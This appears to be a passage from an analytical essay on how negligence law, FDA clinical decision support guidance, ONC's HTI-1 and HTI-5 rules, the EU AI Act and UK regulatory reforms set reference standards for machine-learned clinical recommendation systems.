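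Custom therefore gives doctors a reason to reject good advice. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 patients die under the usual treatment. Following a rule learned from past records saves ten of them but causes four other deaths, so 94 die. A doctor who rejects the rule loses six more patients but has custom as a defence for every death, while a doctor who follows it has departed from custom in the four cases where it did harm.

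Doctors could also be liable for rejecting a system's advice. Hand's reasoning about radios would apply best to a cheap, reliable system that gives doctors information they can't get otherwise. *Helling* adds that acting on the information should be harmless. An alert that a patient is allergic to a prescribed drug nearly fits this description. The vasopressin rule does not, because the drug has risks and no trial has tested the rule. Sepsis alerts fall in between. Checking the patient again is harmless, but most alerts are false alarms, so ignoring one is weak evidence of carelessness.

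If enough hospitals install a system, acting on its advice could become customary. Following the advice would then be easier to defend in court, even though the advice would be no better for patients.

Fear of lawsuits also affects the training data. Aaron and colleagues note that American physicians report a need to practise "defensive medicine", ordering care partly to avoid liability. In the record, a scan ordered for fear of a lawsuit looks like any other scan. A system that imitates the record will recommend such scans to other doctors, whose orders may then help establish the custom that a court consults.

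### What negligence law leaves undecided

Courts rule on a clinician's conduct after an injury, so they can't tell a developer in advance how each type of patient should be treated. They also need to decide only whether the care was acceptable. If three doses of a drug are all acceptable, a court will find in favor of a doctor who gave any of them, without ranking the doses. A developer can use the law to limit what a system recommends, but still needs another standard, such as survival, to choose among the options the law permits.

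The need to prove causation also limits negligence claims, because a patient normally has to show that better care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In the invented example, the usual treatment would have prevented only four of the 94 deaths under the learned rule. The chance that the rule caused any one death is therefore about 4%, unless something in the patient's chart sets the case apart. A family whose doctor rejected the rule has a similar problem, because following it would have saved only ten of the 100 patients who died. Either policy could cause avoidable deaths for years without a court ever ruling on it.

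A future patient with a resistant infection could not realistically sue, because nobody could trace the infection to one doctor's unnecessarily broad prescription. But a patient who was given too narrow an antibiotic knows who prescribed it. Negligence law therefore pushes doctors towards the broader drug, although the threshold in the INSPIRE trials was meant to protect future patients as well.

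The legal standard also varies from place to place. A doctor who follows a practice shared by the whole specialty would usually win in a state that defers to custom, could lose in Washington under *Helling*, and would win in England unless the judge found the practice illogical. A developer who sells one system in all three places therefore can't meet the standard with a single rule. The system could show clinicians how common each option is, which guideline supports it and how strong the evidence is, since witnesses would have to address those facts in any of these courts.

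## Device and software rules: what a system must show

Regulators, unlike courts, deal with the developer and can act before a patient is injured, so they could set in advance the reference standard that a learned system's recommendations must agree with. The American, European and British rules cover what developers must disclose, test and monitor, but mostly leave the choice of reference standard to the developer or the clinician.

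### Which decision support is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software escapes the definition of a device if its intended purpose meets four criteria:

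1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from a monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's details, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

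Software can meet all four criteria and still give bad advice, but the government can bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. Software that fails any criterion is a device. Many devices reach the market through premarket notification, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already sold, so the new product is judged partly against an older one.

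The FDA interprets the four criteria in non-binding guidance. Critics of the 2022 version, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions the statute doesn't contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. On 29 January, the FDA replaced that revision with a lightly corrected version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

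### Accepted sources

The guidance comes closest to setting a reference standard under the second criterion. McDermott's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* reports that in 2022 the FDA wanted the relevance of patient information to a decision to be "well understood and accepted". The 2026 text refers to "well-understood and accepted sources". These include guidelines, peer-reviewed literature and medical textbooks that reflect widely recognised knowledge and practices and are supported by scientific evidence.

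This requirement mainly concerns the information that goes into the software, rather than whether its recommendations agree with guidelines. Suppose a model recommends a blood pressure drug based on age, kidney function and previous prescriptions. Textbooks confirm that these facts matter, but the way the model combines them may not appear in any textbook.

The FDA's example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram supports this reading. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA classes it as a device only because it fails the fourth criterion. Readers are to assume that an example meets every criterion the FDA doesn't fault, so training on past cases is apparently compatible with the second criterion.

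The FDA is stricter in other cases. It would continue to regulate a program that drafts a diagnosis for a radiology report from information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. It is unclear whether a pattern that a model has learned from records counts as such "information", and a developer would be wise to ask the FDA before assuming either answer.

### One recommendation or several

Under the third criterion, software may offer a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not a specific directive. OrderRex's list of ten suggested orders would meet it, but a program that names a single drug would not.

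The 2026 revision relaxes the rule on software that gives a single recommendation. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, such software is still a regulated product, but the FDA will not enforce the requirements if the recommendation is the only plausible option and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's term for plausible is "clinically appropriate", which it does not define.

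A developer can't apply that phrase without a reference standard. A model might give nitrofurantoin a 93% chance of curing a urinary tract infection and another first-line drug a 91% chance. If the developer treats any drug above 90% as appropriate, the software has to list both. If the minimum is 92%, the software can name nitrofurantoin alone. The developer's choice of threshold would then help decide whether the FDA enforces its rules.

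The FDA's examples are more permissive than the wording of its policy. One program covered by the relaxed policy recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although several antibiotics are often acceptable. Another assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single course, such as conservative care or referral to a surgeon. In practice, the agency may tolerate any single suggestion that is not urgent and that a clinician can change.

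### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth criterion matters most for learned systems. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended patients and the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and report the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts, including any missing data. The guidance's example of "best practices" is keeping development and validation data separate, which is good practice in statistics rather than in medicine.

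Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can decide whether a product is a device. Both products rank approved drugs by the outcomes reported in clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer product is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength and a note of which studies best match the patient. The depression product is a device because it leaves out the full reports and doesn't identify the best-matching studies. Its developer could add this information and take the product out of the FDA's oversight without changing its recommendations.

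That rule is sensible for software based on published trials, which a doctor can read and criticise, but it works less well for software based on patterns in records. In the mammogram example, the FDA objects that the doctor can't see which inputs the program used, how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity, or which variables led to the recommendation. Even if a developer supplied all of this, the doctor still wouldn't know whether the patients in those 100,000 cases had received the right follow-up.

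Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion whatever the developer discloses, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which grows under time pressure. It lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. The AI Clinician, which advises on septic shock, would presumably be one too.

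The FDA's distinction between urgent and other decisions assumes that clinicians with enough time will examine the basis of the advice. The doctors in the simulated intensive care ward had time, but they did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

### The criteria applied to two products

Two hypothetical products help doctors choose drugs for high blood pressure, which is rarely an urgent decision. Product A matches the patient's record to a guideline and lists the drugs the guideline recommends. Product B, trained on the records of 80,000 patients, ranks drugs by how well they lowered blood pressure in similar patients.

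| Criterion | Product A (guideline) | Product B (records) |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met with single readings taken at visits | Met on the same condition |
| Medical information | Met | Probably met, because the inputs are ordinary clinical facts |
| Options, not a directive | Met | Met by a ranked list; a single drug only if no other is appropriate |
| Basis open to review | Met by showing the guideline, its date and how the patient fits it | Possible, if the developer describes the data, the validation and the main variables |

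Both products could therefore avoid regulation as devices, although only Product A, because of its design, has to agree with anything outside its own data. The FDA doesn't require Product B to follow the guideline or to have improved patients' health in a trial.

Disclosure would not necessarily expose a confounded recommendation either. If a hospital never recorded severity, as in the example of drugs C and G, a developer could truthfully report the number of patients, the hospital and the accuracy on separate cases, and the recommendation would still be wrong. Disclosing the list of inputs could help, because a doctor who knew what to look for might notice that severity was missing.

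Product A is easier to check because the doctor can look up the guideline and the panel's reasons. It can still repeat a weak or outdated recommendation.

### HTI-1 and its removal

A second American rule applies to the software that holds the records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying this software. Providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare incentive programme, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC's HTI-1 rule separates evidence-based from predictive decision support. It defines the predictive kind by its use of models that "derive relationships from training data", as quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

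Under this rule, Product A would be evidence-based and Product B would be predictive. Watson for Oncology would probably be predictive too, even though experts supplied its labels, because the definition depends on whether a system was trained, not on whose judgement it learned.

Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide what the rule calls source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these attributes, which include a citation for the intervention and its developer, funding, revision date and use of demographic data. For a predictive tool, they also include the output, intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of the training and test data, and information on how well the tool performs. Developers did not have to include predictive tools in their products, but had to supply this information for any they included. Users would then judge for themselves whether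 a tool was valid, fair and safe. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged them to ask their managers and software suppliers for the source attributes.

Such a list could have helped with some of the failures described earlier. A health system would have learned from the entry for the output that its model for finding patients with complex needs predicted cost rather than illness, though the rule would not have prevented the developer from choosing cost.

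In December 2025, within a year of the deadline for meeting these requirements, ONC proposed to abolish them. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the agency received more than 6,400 comments and that the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged.

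The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, is much narrower than the proposal, removing 14 criteria instead of 34, but it adopts this part in full. It ends every source-attribute requirement, for both evidence-based and predictive tools, and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). HTI-1's requirements remain in force until the revised decision-support criterion takes effect on 28 December 2026.

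The requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed ending it, so a lack of demonstrated usefulness is a weak reason to end it. ONC is right that clinicians will seldom read about training data during a visit, but hospitals can use that information when deciding whether to buy or switch on a tool, and they can't easily reconstruct it on their own.

Even Product A will no longer have to cite the guideline behind its advice to be certified. National Law Review notes that customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and the FDA's requirements may still impose such duties. The FDA only recommends its disclosures to developers who want to stay exempt, so a hospital that wants to know what data a model was trained on will often have to require that information in its contract.

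### The EU's duties on training data

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or part of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. For these systems, Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination.

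Meeting these duties would expose some of the problems in medical records. A model trained only on affluent patients in New York may fail the representativeness requirement for use in a public hospital in Naples. If a clinician entered a diagnostic code for pneumonia only to order a screening test, that code is an error in the data.

A record is correct if it names the antibiotic a doctor gave, even if that antibiotic was the wrong one. Data can also represent patients perfectly and still contain poor care. In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 records from a clinic where doctors follow a sound guideline for 80% of patients, and adds 10,000 from a poorer district where they follow it for 40%. The combined data represent the population better, but doctors followed the guideline for only 60% of the patients in them. A system that imitates these records may now give worse advice to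 both groups.

One clause of Article 10, which bears more directly on best practice, requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer who uses cost as a measure of need, or past prescriptions as a measure of good treatment, would have to write that down. An assessor could then challenge the assumption, but the article doesn't specify which assumptions are acceptable.

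These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices.

### Systems that change after release

All of these rules are easiest to apply to software that does not change. Petersen, Smith and colleagues (2021) discussed software that does change in *Recommendations for the safe, effective use of adaptive CDS in the US healthcare system*, a position paper from the American Medical Informatics Association. They define "adaptive" decision support as systems that train themselves and adjust their algorithms as new data arrive, and they argue that managing these systems safely requires coordinated oversight that did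 not exist when they wrote.

Regulators have since developed one tool for this, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes changes in advance, and the regulator authorises those within set limits, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each update. The FDA already uses such plans for devices, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Exempt software doesn't need authorisation, so the developer of Product B could retrain it every week without a plan.

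The limits in a plan have to refer to some reference standard. Suppose a plan allows retraining as long as the new version matches the standard for at least 85% of patients. If the old and new versions both score 85%, each may be wrong about a different 15% of patients, so they could disagree about as many as 30%. At a hospital that treats 10,000 such patients a year, up to 3,000 recommendations could change while the score stayed the same. A better plan would also limit how many recommendations may change, or have clinicians review a sample of those that do.

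The standard that a plan uses to test new versions matters just as much. OrderRex's shift towards opioids for joint pain would pass a test against recent orders but might fail one against a guideline on pain treatment.

In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator. They include change control plans. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) also mentions staged authorisation, in which a product reaches patients under controlled conditions while the developer gathers more evidence, and model cards that describe a system to its users. Britain may therefore introduce a form of disclosure that the United States is abandoning. The Commission also wants clarity on when low-risk decision support is not a medical device, according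 to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*.

Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this did not immediately change the law. For now, developers and hospitals in England work under the existing device rules and the NHS standards that require a safety case.

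Much of the British plan depends on monitoring after release. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said of AI products that "they learn, they adapt, they drift", and the Commission wants the regulator to be able to withdraw products that stop working well (Eastern Eye, *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*). Software that never changes also needs monitoring, because medical practice changes.

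A regulator that monitors only a model's accuracy can miss harm to patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model's AUROC rose while more patients died. Detecting such harm requires comparing patients whose doctors used the model with similar patients whose doctors did not.

Staged authorisation could provide that comparison. One of the British proposals is an "L plate" for AI, named after the sign that learner drivers display. Clinicians would try out a new model under close supervision before it was used more widely. The MHRA could have hospitals start using a model in random order, as suggested for the vasopressin rule, and compare those using it with those still waiting.
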